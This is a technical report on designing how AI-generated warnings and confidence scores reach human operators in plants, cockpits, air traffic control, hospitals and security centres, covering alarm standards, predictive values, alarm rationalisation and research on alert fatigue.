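# Presenting AI warnings and confidence levels to human operators

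## What an alert does and what changes when an AI system raises it

An alert is any signal meant to draw an operator's attention to something in the system they are monitoring. The operator may be a pilot, an air traffic controller, a nurse, a technician at a chemical plant or an analyst guarding a computer network. Alerts help because no operator can follow every reading all the time. EEMUA, an association of industrial companies that publishes a standard guide to alarm systems, says these systems are meant to prevent, control and mitigate the effects of abnormal situations.

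Most alerts still come from simple rules, such as lighting a lamp and sounding a horn when a reading passes a limit. A growing number come from software that infers a danger from many readings at once, often before the danger occurs, and that can estimate how likely the alert is to be correct. Designers then have to fit an uncertain warning, sometimes about the future, into an interface built for simple limits.

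### A conventional alarm, from sensor to response

Engineers at a chemical plant might set a limit for a storage tank, the alarm setpoint, at 85% full. A sensor measures the level of liquid and sends the reading to the control system, which raises an alarm when the level passes the setpoint. The IEC's *Management of alarm systems for the process industries* (2022), the main international standard for such plants, calls this an absolute alarm, and one tank can have several of them (high-high, high, low, low-low). The engineers also give the alarm a priority based on how soon the operator must act and what happens otherwise. The priority determines the colour of the light and the kind of sound.

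The operator notices the alarm and presses a key to acknowledge it. In the IEC definition, acknowledging an alarm only confirms that the operator has recognised it. The tank is still filling, so the operator must find the cause, perhaps a valve stuck open, and close the inlet. The standard divides this work into detecting, diagnosing and responding. The alarm clears once the level has fallen far enough.

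The setpoint has to leave time for all of this. The OPC Foundation's *Alarms*, part of a technical standard for exchanging data between industrial machines, describes a typical timeline in which, if nobody acts, the process crosses a further threshold where consequences begin, such as a tank overflowing, product spoiling or a fire starting. If the level in the example rises by one percentage point a minute, a setpoint of 85% gives the operator fifteen minutes before the overflow. An alarm set at 98% would be just as accurate but nearly useless, because it would leave only two minutes.

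According to *Alarm Management*, the consultancy exida's phrase-by-phrase commentary on the industrial definition, an alarm must reach the operator, not just an engineer or a manager. It must also indicate a problem rather than a normal state such as a stopped pump, and it must require a timely response. A control-system limit that only writes to a log is therefore not an alarm.

Aircraft alerts follow much the same sequence. The US Federal Aviation Administration's rule for alerts in large aeroplanes, *14 CFR 25.1322 amendment 131* (2022), requires the more urgent alerts to reach the crew through at least two senses. The crew must normally be able to acknowledge and suppress each attention-getting cue, and the alert must disappear when the condition that triggered it ends.

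### An AI warning, from data to message

TotalEnergies' refinery in Port Arthur, Texas, has a delayed coker, a unit that heats heavy oil residue until it cracks into lighter products and solid coke. A steam turbine drives one of the unit's compressors. When the steam pressure dipped, the compressor could trip, which forced a shutdown and made the plant burn off gas in its flares. Operators could have protected the compressor by switching off less important equipment, but they didn't have time. A low-pressure alarm on the steam line could not have helped much, because it goes off only after the dip has begun.

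TotalEnergies and the automation company Honeywell therefore tested a machine-learning system that uses data from the refinery's control systems. According to Control Global's *Honeywell’s predictive AI proves itself at TotalEnergies* (2025), the system warned of five pressure dips an average of 12 minutes ahead, within the target of 10 to 15 minutes. The operators used the time to shed non-critical processes and kept the compressor running. The article doesn't report how many false alarms the system raised or how many dips it missed, so the five successes show that such forecasts are possible but not how far an operator should trust the next one.

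A typical AI warning system collects current and recent values of many measurements. A model fitted to past records turns them into a score, such as 0.8 for a pressure dip within the next 15 minutes. The score is a confidence score if it represents how likely the output is to be right. When the score rises above a threshold the designers have chosen, say 0.7, the system shows the operator a message. The message may contain only the predicted event, or also its expected time, the score, a probable cause and a suggested action.

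The threshold resembles the tank alarm's setpoint but serves a different purpose. A level above 85% is the condition the tank alarm is meant to report, whereas a score above 0.7 is only evidence of a condition that somebody still has to confirm or that has not happened yet.

### Five workplaces

A clear example on the flight deck is the predictive windshear warning. The FAA's *AC 25.1322-1* (2010), an advisory circular on flight crew alerts, lists it among the most urgent warnings. Windshear is a sudden change in wind speed or direction, and it is most dangerous close to the ground. A predictive system looks for it ahead of the aeroplane so that the crew can act before flying into it.

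The software that US air traffic controllers use for en route aircraft includes a Conflict Probe. It combines surveillance data, route information and a model of each aircraft's trajectory, and alerts the controller up to 20 minutes before two aircraft may come too close (Ruskin and Clebone Ruskin, 2025, *Signal Design Handbook*). Neither the Conflict Probe nor a windshear predictor needs machine learning, but "AI warning" here covers any alert that a model infers from data, as opposed to one triggered when a single measurement crosses a fixed limit. With or without machine learning, the operator has to decide whether to believe a warning about a danger that can't yet be seen.

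Process plants have warnings like the one at Port Arthur. Hospitals use models that combine a patient's heart rate, temperature, blood tests and other records into a risk score for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. These models notify a nurse or doctor when the score passes a threshold. In a security operations centre, where analysts watch an organisation's computers for intruders, a model can learn each user account's usual behaviour and raise an alert when, for example, a payroll clerk's account starts copying engineering files at three in the morning.

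### What is different for the operator

A tank gauge is normally right, and a reading of 86% needs no interpretation. A warning with a score of 0.8 may be false even when the system works as intended. If the scores are well calibrated, meaning that they match how often the predicted events occur, one in five warnings with that score will be false. An operator who sees only a red light cannot know this. In a handbook written with FAA funding, the anaesthesia specialists Ruskin and Clebone Ruskin suggest that a display could show how likely a predicted loss of separation between aircraft is, and that controllers might trust the equipment more as a result.

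Many AI warnings also concern the future, so the operator may not be able to check them by looking at a gauge, as they can after a tank alarm. Twelve minutes before a pressure dip, the steam gauge may still read normal. It is also less clear when such a warning should end. The tank alarm clears because the level has gone down, but a sepsis score may drop back below its threshold because the patient is recovering, or because a new laboratory result has shifted the estimate while the infection continues. A successful response can also make it impossible to verify the warning. If a doctor gives antibiotics because of a warning and the patient stays well, nobody can be sure whether the warning was right.

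The cause may also not be visible on any single instrument. *ControlRooms Unveils First Agentic Troubleshooting System For Chemical & Energy Operations*, a press release on Chemical Online from a company that sells such a system to chemical producers, describes models that learn the normal pattern across thousands of process variables and detect departures from it before conventional alarms go off. This is a vendor's description and gives no evidence of how well the product performs. Such a departure can occur while every reading is within its own limit. A flow of 40 litres a minute may be normal, and so may a valve that is 70% open, but a valve that has to open to 70% to let through 40 litres suggests a blockage. An operator diagnosing a tank alarm can start at the tank, but here the operator first has to work out where to look, unless the message helps.

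Lastly, the error rate can change without anything breaking. The Conflict Probe does not account for aircraft that may fly closer together than usual, such as a formation, or for very heavy aircraft, such as the Airbus A380, which controllers must give more room. It would probably give unnecessary alerts when a formation passes through, and late or missing ones when the traffic includes many heavy aircraft, although the software is the same. Control Global reports that the team at Port Arthur thought adding outside factors such as weather would improve the predictions. An alarm with a fixed limit can also fail, for example when a sensor drifts or a float sticks, but a technician can find those faults by testing the part. To find out that a model does worse in a cold winter, somebody has to compare its warnings with what happened during one.

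### Right and wrong alerts

Signal detection theory, a branch of psychology and engineering that deals with telling signals from noise, sorts the result of every decision to alert or stay silent into four outcomes. For a system that predicts steam pressure dips they are:

- Hit: the system warns at 14:00 and the pressure dips at 14:12.
- Miss: the pressure dips at 14:12 and no warning came.
- False alert: the system warns at 14:00 and the pressure holds steady all afternoon.
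- Correct silence: there is no warning and no dip.

Whether a forecast counts as a hit or a false alert depends on a time window that the designer has to choose. If the pressure dips at 14:40, forty minutes after the warning, then with a fifteen-minute window the warning is a false alert and the dip is a miss, while with a one-hour window the two together are a single hit. Two suppliers whose systems behave identically can therefore report very different error rates if they use different windows.

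A nuisance alert correctly detects the condition it was designed to detect but needs no response. Ruskin and Clebone Ruskin describe two aircraft on curved approaches to parallel runways. For a moment the aircraft head towards each other, and the conflict alert goes off because they would collide if both stayed on their present course. The controller knows that both are about to turn, as the published procedure requires.

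The FAA circular's distinction between false and nuisance alerts is less useful for AI warnings. Under the circular, an alert is false only if the alerting system or its sensor has failed, and an inappropriate alert from a system working as designed is a nuisance alert. Nearly every mistaken AI warning would then be a nuisance alert, since the score did cross the threshold and nothing was broken. That category would include both a sepsis warning for a patient without sepsis and one for a patient whom the doctor is already treating for it. Fixing the first requires a better model or a different threshold, while fixing the second requires a way to tell the system that treatment has begun. In what follows, an alert is false whenever the dangerous condition is absent, whether or not any equipment has failed.

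How often alerts turn out to be true depends heavily on how rare the danger is. The base rate is the share of all monitored cases in which the dangerous condition occurs. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of alerts that are true:

PPV = hits ÷ (hits + false alerts)

Suppose, with invented figures, that a hospital monitors 10,000 patients and 100 of them develop sepsis, a base rate of 1%. The model raises an alert for 80 of those 100 and for 5% of the other 9,900, which makes 495 false alerts. Only 80 of the 575 alerts are true, so the PPV is about 14%. On wards where the base rate is 10%, the same model would produce 800 true alerts and 450 false ones per 10,000 patients. The PPV would rise to 64% because sepsis is more common there, not because the model has improved. A nurse on the first set of wards would find no sepsis in about six of every seven alerts. The hospital could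 not work this out from a supplier who quoted only the 80% and the 5%, because it would also need the base rate.

Operators respond to silence as well as to alerts. Compliance is acting on an alert, as when a controller sees a conflict alert flash and tells one aircraft to turn. Reliance is assuming all is well when there is no alert, as when a security analyst leaves a server's logs unread overnight because the monitoring system has raised no alerts. Both are reasonable with a good system, but a design that encourages one does not necessarily encourage the other. Repeated false or unneeded alerts can reduce compliance, an effect known as alarm fatigue.

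Automation bias is following a machine's output when other available evidence shows it to be wrong. For example, a nurse leaves a patient on routine observation because the sepsis score on the screen is low, even though the patient is feverish and confused and her blood pressure is falling. If the score were the only information the nurse had, relying on it would not be automation bias.

### The same words in different industries

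Alerting terms can change meaning when an AI product moves from one industry to another. On the flight deck, "alert" is the general term, and "warning" is the category for conditions that need an immediate response, ranked above "caution" and "advisory". Usage varies even there. The US Department of Transportation's *Considerations for Alerting* (2013) distinguishes FAA documents that appear to use "alert" for normal indications as well, such as a light that shows which mode is on, from those that reserve it for abnormal conditions.

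Process plants mainly use the term "alarm", which they define by the response it requires, and some industrial guides use "alert" for a lesser message that does not interrupt anyone. The medical standard, IEC 60601-1-8, separates the alarm condition (the patient's oxygen is low) from the alarm signal (the light or sound that indicates it). It does not define "alarm" itself, as the Johner Institute, a consultancy for medical device makers, points out. The text of IEC (2020) uses "information signals" for signals unrelated to an alarm condition, and a summary of the latest amendment, also IEC (2020), equates these with "advisories". In a cockpit, however, an advisory is an alert, and the crew may have to act on it.

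Definitions conflict most over "warning", which for a pilot means something that requires an immediate reaction. Ruskin and Clebone Ruskin cite a 1995 scheme by the psychologist James Bliss and two colleagues, in which an alarm indicates a danger that is already present, an alert indicates one that may arrive soon, and a warning is a permanent sign of an unchanging hazard, such as a notice that a runway is closed. Air traffic control has not adopted this scheme, but designers will meet it in the research literature.

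This report uses "alert" as the general term. An "alarm" is an alert that calls for a timely response, and a "notification" is a message that operators can consult but that does not interrupt them. An "AI warning" can have any degree of urgency, while "warning category" refers to the top aviation category.

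## Deciding whether an AI output should interrupt anyone

A model can score every pump, patient or user account once a minute, and somebody has to decide which scores may interrupt an operator. An interruption takes the operator's attention even when the message is correct. *Why is alarm management an issue?*, a guidance page from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, describes an extreme case in which staff at the Milford Haven refinery faced a barrage of alarms for five hours before a major incident.

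### What counts as an alarm

In the process industries, an alarm is a visible or audible signal to the operator of a malfunction, deviation or abnormal condition "requiring a timely response". exida's *When is an alarm not an alarm?* quotes this definition, which appears in ISA-18.2, the International Society of Automation's alarm standard, and in IEC 62682, which the IEC adapted from ISA-18.2. Messages that control systems announce as alarms can fail this definition simply because the operator's action is not urgent.

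ISA lists the 2016 edition of ISA-18.2 as current, and its committee has begun a third revision. The current edition of IEC's own standard dates from 2022, and IEC describes its technical changes as minor and based on ISA's 2016 text.

EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024), the fourth edition of the guide known as EEMUA 191, separates alarms from three similar functions and includes a flowchart for choosing between them. EEMUA's own glossary defines the alert, and exida describes the prompt and the event:

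- Alarm: an abnormal condition needs a timely response, as when a tank is about to overflow.
- Alert: a change may need assessment or action "when time allows", in the words of EEMUA's *Alert*. A slowly clogging filter would qualify. In the terms used here, this is a notification.
- Prompt: the operator must respond in time, but as part of normal operation, for example by authorising the next step of a batch.
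- Event: the system records something for later analysis and shows the operator nothing.

Under the FAA circular on flight crew alerts, conditions that do not require the crew's awareness "should not generate an alert". This allows more alerts than the process-industry rule does, because pilots may need to know about a fault that affects a later decision even if they can do nothing about it now. A sensor failure may need no alert in an aeroplane with several such sensors, but should produce one in an aeroplane with only one. By the same reasoning, a crew doesn't need to be told that a model has lost one of its inputs if the others still support a sound prediction.

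The FAA also advises designers to inhibit an alert when it could cause a hazard by distracting the crew or prompting them to respond. An output may therefore justify interrupting the crew during cruise but not during take-off.

### Four questions for a proposed alert

The definitions and guidance can be turned into four questions, which a design team can ask in order.

**Is the condition abnormal?** Many models detect departures from a learned pattern, but these are not always problems. A plant's yearly start-up is unusual, and so is a payroll clerk's account copying thousands of files during a planned move to a new server. Emerson Automation Experts' *Best Practices with Alarm Management*, a blog post from an equipment supplier, ties "abnormal" to having a consequence. This is a useful criterion for anomaly detectors because, if the team cannot name what will go wrong, the output shows only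 that something is rare.

**Is there an action this operator can take?** HSE wants every alarm to have a defined response. "Start pump B, then stop pump A" is a good response, but "Monitor the situation" is a poor one because monitoring is already the operator's job. The response can also be an assessment, since HSE refers to conditions that require timely "assessment or action". A sepsis warning can therefore meet this test if the nurse is to examine the patient and take a blood sample within a set time, even though nobody yet knows whether the patient has sepsis. An unexplained anomaly score for a compressor with 200 sensors is harder to justify because the operator doesn't know where to look.

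**Is there time, and is the time short?** A tank alarm set too high comes too late to be of use, but a prediction can also come so early that it does not need to interrupt. The standards' definition gives no number of minutes, but a team can work out a limit for each case. EEMUA's *Operator Response Time* defines that quantity as the time between the alarm and the moment when action is required to prevent the consequence. For a prediction:

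operator response time = time until the consequence − time the action takes to work

The operator must be able to notice the message and diagnose the problem within the operator response time. If not, the team needs an earlier warning, a faster action or an automatic response. A silent message is enough if the operator is sure to find it in time during routine checks. An interruption is justified when the operator response time is long enough to notice the message and diagnose the problem, but shorter than the longest gap between routine checks plus the time needed for diagnosis.

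The warnings at Port Arthur came about 12 minutes before a steam pressure dip. If shedding equipment takes four minutes (an invented figure), the operators have eight minutes to start. They may not happen to open the right screen in that time, so the warning should interrupt them. Because predicted times are uncertain, the calculation should use the shortest plausible time rather than the average.

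**Would the operator learn of it soon enough without the alert?** Emerson's criteria for a good alarm include being unique. An AI warning that arrives with an existing low-flow alarm gives the operator a second alert to acknowledge and no new information. The warning is useful for the extra time it gives, so the team should compare its timing with that of the existing alarm and with when operators notice the problem themselves. If past records show that operators had usually begun to respond before the model's score crossed the threshold, the warning offers them little. The team should be careful about answering "yes", though, because an operator who spots a problem on a quiet afternoon may miss it during an upset.

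### Why predictions often fail the test

ISA's *Enhanced and Advanced Alarm Methods* (2012) excluded model-based predictive alarming. According to its scope statement, these techniques often produce no explicit message to the operator, and the messages they do produce are often alerts in the industrial sense, not alarms. The reasons given are that these messages lack immediate urgency and that the alarm system may be unable to treat them as alarms.

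The document predates most of today's machine learning, but its point about urgency does not depend on how good the model is. A better model may even make the problem more common. If engineers improve a forecast so that it gives three days' notice instead of 20 minutes, the plant has more time to plan, but the control room operator no longer has a reason to act at once.

The response to a warning tends to be less definite the earlier the warning comes. Twenty minutes before a failure, an operator may have to choose between switching equipment and shutting it down. A week before, the choices include inspecting the machine, ordering a part, changing the production schedule and waiting for more data, and most of these decisions are not the operator's. The person who can act on a forecast of bearing failure is usually a maintenance planner, who does not work in the control room.

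There is still a case for making such forecasts available to operators, which can be done without sounding a horn. Operators know the plant, may see a connection that the planner would miss, and have more options when they get information early.

### Other places for the output

A notification on the operator's own screen suits information that may change a decision during the shift, such as a forecast that steam will be short in the afternoon. The FAA advises putting advisory information where the crew is expected to scan periodically. The same applies in a control room, because operators will see a silent message only if they look where it appears. The notification should not appear in the alarm list. exida blames overloaded alarm systems partly on plants that use the alarm summary to tell operators everything they need to know.

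A worklist entry is better for a task that needs to be completed within hours or days. It can carry a deadline and the name of the person responsible, and it stays open until someone closes it. A hospital could list patients with moderate sepsis scores for a specialist nurse to review every two hours, and a security centre could queue unusual logins the same way. The list has to be short enough for people to finish, or it will just move the overload to another screen.

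Some conditions worsen gradually, with no obvious point at which to act. A trend display shows an engineer how fast a heat exchanger is losing efficiency and whether last week's cleaning helped, which a single message cannot do. Trend displays are a poor way to catch sudden changes, though, because nobody watches every graph.

Sending the message to another role is often the most important change. ISA's *Guidelines for Non-alarm Notifications* (2023) covers alerts, prompts and notices (messages that need no timely response) for people other than the operator. Routing matters for alarms too, because operators may be walking around the plant or working offsite, as Fitzpatrick, Metzger and colleagues point out in *Applying alarm management*. A message to the central control room may then miss the person who has to respond. But a message sent elsewhere may end up with nobody. OPC Foundation's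 *Annex C Mapping to EEMUA (Informative)* describes an industrial alert as having no serious consequence if someone ignores or misses it. Many AI forecasts don't fit that description, because ignoring them does no harm today but becomes expensive next week. These forecasts need a named recipient, a due date and a second person to receive the message if the first does not respond.

Finally, the system can give its output only when someone asks. An engineer planning an October shutdown, for example, might ask how likely each pump is to last until then. Answering on request interrupts nobody and gives people the information while they are making the decision, but it cannot help anyone who has no reason to ask.

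### A pump bearing in the alarm record

Plants make these decisions in a procedure called rationalisation. In ISA's *Alarm Identification and Rationalization* (2016), a team compares each existing or proposed alarm with the criteria in the site's alarm philosophy, the document that sets its rules for alarms. If the alarm meets them, the team records its type, setpoint, cause, consequence and operator action, then assigns a priority and a class, which determines administrative requirements. For an AI warning, the time available and the recipient are also worth recording, because predictions often fail on those two points.

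Suppose pump A supplies cooling water to a process unit and pump B is on standby. An operator needs ten minutes to start pump B and open its valves. A model monitors pump A's vibration, bearing temperature and motor current, and the supplier proposes an alarm whenever the model's score for a bearing failure within ten days exceeds the threshold. The middle column of the table shows the team's record for that proposal, and the right-hand column shows a separate entry for a much later stage of the same fault. All figures are invented.

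| Entry | Failure predicted within days | Failure predicted within the hour |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Wear, poor lubrication or misalignment | The same, with bearing temperature now rising fast |
| Consequence | Pump A stops; the unit loses cooling water and shuts down | The same |
| Action | Obtain and fit a new bearing | Start pump B, then stop pump A |
| Shortest time until failure | 4 days | 40 minutes |
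| Time the action takes | 2 days | 10 minutes |
| Time left before action must start | 2 days | 30 minutes |
| Recipient | Maintenance planner | Control room operator |
| Result | Maintenance notification with a due date | Alarm |

A failing bearing is certainly abnormal, so the proposal passes the first question. It fails the second for the control room operator, who cannot fit a bearing. The operator could switch to pump B immediately but does not need to on the day of the warning, and the planner may prefer to choose the time. The planner has two days to start and reads the worklist every morning, so they will see a silent entry in time. The message is still necessary because the next routine vibration survey is three weeks away.

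If the warning appears at 5 p.m. on Friday and the planner returns at 8 a.m. on Monday, nobody will read it for 63 hours, which is longer than the two days available. The record therefore needs a weekend rule that sends the warning to the maintenance supervisor on call, interrupting someone who can arrange the repair.

Once the planner has set a date, the operator gets a prompt to authorise the changeover to pump B when the repair crew is ready. Meanwhile, the system can store the daily scores as events so an engineer can later see how early the fault showed.

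An alarm would be justified if a rapid rise in bearing temperature cut the shortest expected time to failure to 40 minutes. Switching to pump B takes ten minutes, so the operator would have 30 minutes to begin, but might not look at that pump's screen again for an hour. An existing high-vibration alarm doesn't make the new one redundant if it typically sounds only five minutes before the pump fails. The new alarm should have its own text, with the new time and the instruction to start pump B, because an operator who saw only the old maintenance message in a brighter colour would have to work out what had changed.

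A more serious consequence would not by itself justify interrupting the control room operator. If pump B were out for repair while pump A's failure was still days away, losing pump A would be worse, and the planner should move the job to the top of the list. The operator would still have nothing urgent to do. If the temperature then rose, the recorded action of starting pump B would not work. The team would need a second response for that case, such as reducing the unit's load and shutting it down in a controlled way, and would have to check that 40 minutes is enough time for it.

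ISA notes that teams at new plants have no alarm history and may need to rationalise some alarms again after gaining experience. Teams at an old plant are in the same position when they install a new model. The four days in the pump record are an estimate until several bearings have failed, or staff have opened several pumps after a warning and measured the wear.

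## How false and surplus alerts change what operators do

However carefully a team rationalises its AI warnings, some false and unneeded ones will reach operators, who adjust to the alerts they get. The harmful result is alert fatigue, which researchers rarely define well enough to measure. *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (Ray, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) examined 22 systematic reviews of electronic alerts for clinicians. Only one gave a working definition of alert fatigue, and it used the number of alerts as a stand-in.

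### Four processes under one name

A nurse who does not respond to a sepsis warning may have learned that most of these warnings are false. This is the cry-wolf effect, which leads operators to respond more slowly or not at all.

An operator may answer only some warnings, in about the proportion that turn out to be true. Psychologists call this probability matching. She still uses the system, but she can't tell true warnings from false ones, so her choice of which to answer is close to random.

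A warning can also disrupt the work of an operator who believes it, for example by interrupting her halfway through calculating a dose. Ruskin and Clebone Ruskin describe a "resumption lag", the time an operator needs to gather their thoughts and resume the earlier task. They also cite research in which irrelevant sounds kept disrupting people's attention however often they heard them, so practice is unlikely to remove this disruption.

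Finally, an operator may have more alerts, or more other work, than one person can handle, and so leave a warning unanswered that she would have answered on a less busy night.

| Process | Likely sign in the records | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Learned distrust | Responses to one type of alert slow down or stop, even on quiet shifts | Fewer false alerts of that type, and feedback on which ones were true |
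| Probability matching | Operators answer a steady share of identical alerts, and pick true ones no more often than chance | Data for a quick check, or alerts that show how likely they are to be true |
| Interruption | Errors and delays in the interrupted task, after true alerts too | A silent notification, a better moment, or a way to tell the system that someone has already acted |
| Overload | Responses to all types fall when the operator is busy | Fewer alerts in total, automated filtering, less other work or more staff |

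The signs in the middle column follow from how each process works, but nobody has validated them as a diagnostic test. Ray and colleagues reason similarly about an earlier study of alerts on doctors' orders. Clinicians wrongly overrode drug-interaction alerts more often than other types, although they overrode another type more often overall. General fatigue should have produced similar override rates for every type. The clinicians may have underestimated the danger of drug interactions, perhaps because the alerts conveyed severity poorly. If so, reducing the number of interaction alerts would be the wrong remedy and could lead clinicians to miss dangerous interactions.

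### Responses when most alarms are false

A low PPV is common, and *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger* (Getty, Swets and colleagues, 1995) points out that it occurs even with very sensitive detectors set to very strict thresholds. Getty and colleagues measured how quickly people responded to warnings with different PPVs. Most responses were immediate when the PPV was 0.39 or higher, but people were clearly slower at 0.25, the lowest value tested.

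Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, studied whether people responded to alarms at all. They gave 138 students a demanding manual task and interrupted it with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the share of true alarms. The rest answered every alarm or none.

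*Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) reports the most detailed experiments. Participants playing a chemical plant operator did mental arithmetic to order supplies while an alarm system inspected containers of the finished product. At each red light, they had five seconds to decide whether to send the container for rework. In all five groups, the system caught 80% of the bad containers and wrongly flagged 40% of the good ones. The researchers varied only the proportion of bad containers, so the share of alarms that were correct (the PPV) ranged from 0.1 to 0.9 across the groups.

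In the first experiment, 56 students had no way to check whether an alarm was true. By the second half, the group whose alarms had a PPV of 0.1 answered about 16% of them, while the groups at 0.7 and 0.9 answered nearly all. Responses varied among the 35 students whose alarms had a PPV of 0.5 or less: 16 ignored more than 90% of alarms, 16 answered some and skipped others, and three answered practically all.

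Ignoring them all was the better strategy for a PPV below 0.5, given how the experiment paid people. At a PPV of 0.3, someone who ignores every alarm is right 70% of the time. Someone who answers a random 30% of alarms is right in 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 58% of cases. But this holds only if a miss costs no more than an unnecessary response. In general, answering pays when:

PPV × cost of a miss > (1 − PPV) × cost of an unnecessary response

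When only one alarm in ten is true (a PPV of 0.1), operators should answer every alarm if a miss is more than nine times as bad as a needless response, as it often is in a refinery or on a hospital ward. Manzey and colleagues therefore recommend binding orders to respond to every alarm where misses are far more serious than needless responses and operators cannot check the alarms.

How far compliance drops is hard to predict. *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems* (Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk, 2014) reports an experiment with 44 students on a similar task. Those with an ordinary two-state alarm and a PPV of 0.43 answered 38 of 68 alarms, or 56%, whereas people in an earlier study with the same task and PPV had answered about 70%. *Human operators' blind compliance, reliance, and dependence behaviors* (Schuler and Yang, 2022) pools 68 results from eight publications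 in which people could not check the raw data. On average, compliance rose by about eight percentage points for every ten-point rise in PPV. It is well established that compliance falls as PPV falls, but most of the evidence comes from laboratory tasks with little at stake, such as the experiment by Wiczorek and colleagues, where a wrong decision cost the participant four euro cents.

### When the operator can check

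In their second experiment, Manzey and colleagues let 80 new participants open a picture of the container that showed for certain whether the alarm was true. Each check took about eight seconds, during which they could not work on their orders. The cry-wolf effect almost disappeared. Even in the group with a PPV of 0.1, most people checked nearly every alarm, and the group made the right decision after 98% of alarms. The figure was 87% in the group whose alarms were nearly always true, where people often trusted the alarm without checking.

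Checking alarms reduced the number of orders participants completed. The three groups with the lowest PPVs completed about 61 on average, compared with 75 in the first experiment. When the researchers made each check take about 14 seconds, people still checked most alarms. Adding a third task reduced checking more. The group at a PPV of 0.1 then ignored most of its alarms, and three of its 12 members ignored more than 90%.

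This supports putting the evidence for an AI warning, such as the steam-pressure trend behind a forecast dip, one click away. It also shows that distrust and overload interact, since a check that operators make on a quiet shift may be the first thing they drop on a busy one. But few real checks are as quick and conclusive as the one in the laboratory. A nurse who examines a patient after a sepsis warning needs much longer than eight seconds and may still not know whether the warning was right.

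### The accuracy below which an aid stops helping

Designers often hear that an automated aid must be right at least 70% of the time. The figure comes from an analysis that Wickens and Dixon published in 2007. They collected 35 comparisons, from 16 studies, between people working with an imperfect aid and people working without one. They scored each comparison by whether the aid had made performance significantly better or worse, and fitted a line through the scores. The line crossed from harm to benefit at a reliability of 0.70, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.63 to 0.77. Reliability here means:

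(hits + correct silences) ÷ all cases

Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), in *Separation Management*, repeated the exercise for the FAA with a stricter method, excluding studies without a proper comparison group and using the size of each effect, not just its statistical significance. From 34 comparisons in 12 studies, they estimated a crossover of 0.65, but the interval ran from 0.39 to 0.72. Only two of the 12 studies had found any harm, and both came from the same research group and used similar tasks. Without them, there would be no crossover to calculate. Rein and colleagues also looked for a minimum PPV but found no reliable relationship between PPV and benefit.

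The 70% rule is particularly misleading for rare dangers, because most of the cases counted as correct are ones where the system rightly gave no alert. The invented sepsis model from earlier gave 80 true alerts and 495 false ones among 10,000 patients. It also correctly gave no alert for 9,405 patients without sepsis, so its reliability is 95%, although only 14% of its alerts are true. A model that never raised an alert would score 99%. Rein and colleagues met the same problem when they assessed the Conflict Probe. Its score was above the whole interval for the crossover when they included a generous count of aircraft pairs for which it had rightly given no alert, and below the interval when they included none of those pairs. A purchaser should therefore ask for hits, misses, false alerts and the number of cases rather than a single accuracy figure.

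### Whether false alerts also weaken reliance

The psychologist Joachim Meyer distinguished compliance from reliance and proposed that false alerts weaken compliance while misses weaken reliance. If so, a plant that accepts many false alerts to avoid misses will get slower responses to alerts, but its operators will still be able to leave a silent system alone. Other researchers, including Rice in 2009 and Dixon, Wickens and McCarley in 2007, found that false alerts weakened both. The literature is muddled. Manzey and colleagues count a 2006 experiment by Dixon and Wickens as support for Meyer, while Ruskin and Clebone Ruskin count it as evidence against him.

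The results that Rein and colleagues collected differ widely between experiments. In the 2007 study, students flew a simulated aircraft with an aid that was right 60% of the time. When all its errors were false alerts, they performed more than two standard deviations worse than with no aid. When its errors were misses, one measure fell by one standard deviation and another rose slightly, but neither change was significant. In the 2006 study, which used drones and an aid that was right 64% of the time, false alerts and misses did about equal harm. A baggage-screening experiment in *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use*, a thesis at Flinders University, used an aid that was right 95% of the time and also found no evidence that false alerts did more harm than misses.

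Manzey and colleagues saw no effect of false alerts on reliance, but their design made one hard to detect. They varied only the base rate, so the people who got the most false alerts also had the most reason to trust the system when it gave no alert. Ruskin and Clebone Ruskin report that Chancey and colleagues concluded in 2017 that false alerts are not always worse than misses and that designers have to consider how people will use the system. A team introducing an AI warning should expect false alerts to reduce compliance. It should measure reliance by recording how often operators look at the raw data when the system gives no alert.

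Distrust can also spread from one alert to another. Ruskin and Clebone Ruskin describe a series of studies by Rice and others in which people worked with eight signals. When one began to make errors, participants quickly lost trust in the other seven, which were still perfect. A poor AI warning could therefore reduce trust in the established alarms beside it, and a trial of the new warning alone would not reveal this. *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms* (2024), on air traffic control in West Africa, raises the same concern about false conflict alerts that sound like other alerts. The system there recorded 315 conflict alerts in 11 months, about one a day. That is too few to overload anyone, so any harm would probably come from distrust. According to the international controllers' federation IFATCA (2025), nuisance alerts have led some air traffic service providers to deactivate their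 safety systems completely.

### Alerts that operators were right to ignore

The best-known field figures come from US air traffic control. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, classified two kinds of alert, one for aircraft on course to come too close to each other and one for aircraft flying too low. Ruskin and Clebone Ruskin report these estimates of the share that needed no intervention by a controller:

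| Alert | En route | Near airports |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict alert | 62% | 44% |
| Minimum safe altitude warning | 91% | 61% |

Operators may leave alerts unanswered for reasons other than fatigue. *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* used recorded data from en route, approach and tower facilities and found that controllers did not respond to most alerts. Many alerts were so short that the controller must have already dealt with the problem, or it had resolved itself. When controllers did act, they had usually done so before the alert went off. These controllers were doing their job well, and the alerts came too late to give them new information.

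Override rates alone are a poor measure of fatigue because some overrides may be appropriate, and hospital research has mostly not addressed this problem. Of the 22 reviews that Ray and colleagues examined, ten reported how often clinicians overrode alerts, but only three reported whether the overrides were appropriate. Ray and colleagues suggest measuring fatigue as a significant and lasting fall in the rate of appropriate responses, compared with an earlier baseline and after allowing for other causes. They present this as a hypothesis that still needs testing. The measure would also not work for a new AI system whose warnings staff find useless from the first week, because there would be no good baseline for responses to fall from.

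Surplus alerts are still harmful despite this objection, because a controller who has already turned the aircraft has to look at the flashing symbol and work out that it concerns the same pair. A more accurate model will not help, but an earlier warning might, as might a button that tells the system the operator has acted. US air traffic systems have no such button. Ruskin and Clebone Ruskin recommend one that would silence the alert while the software keeps monitoring the aircraft.

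### Nurses' accounts from 2026

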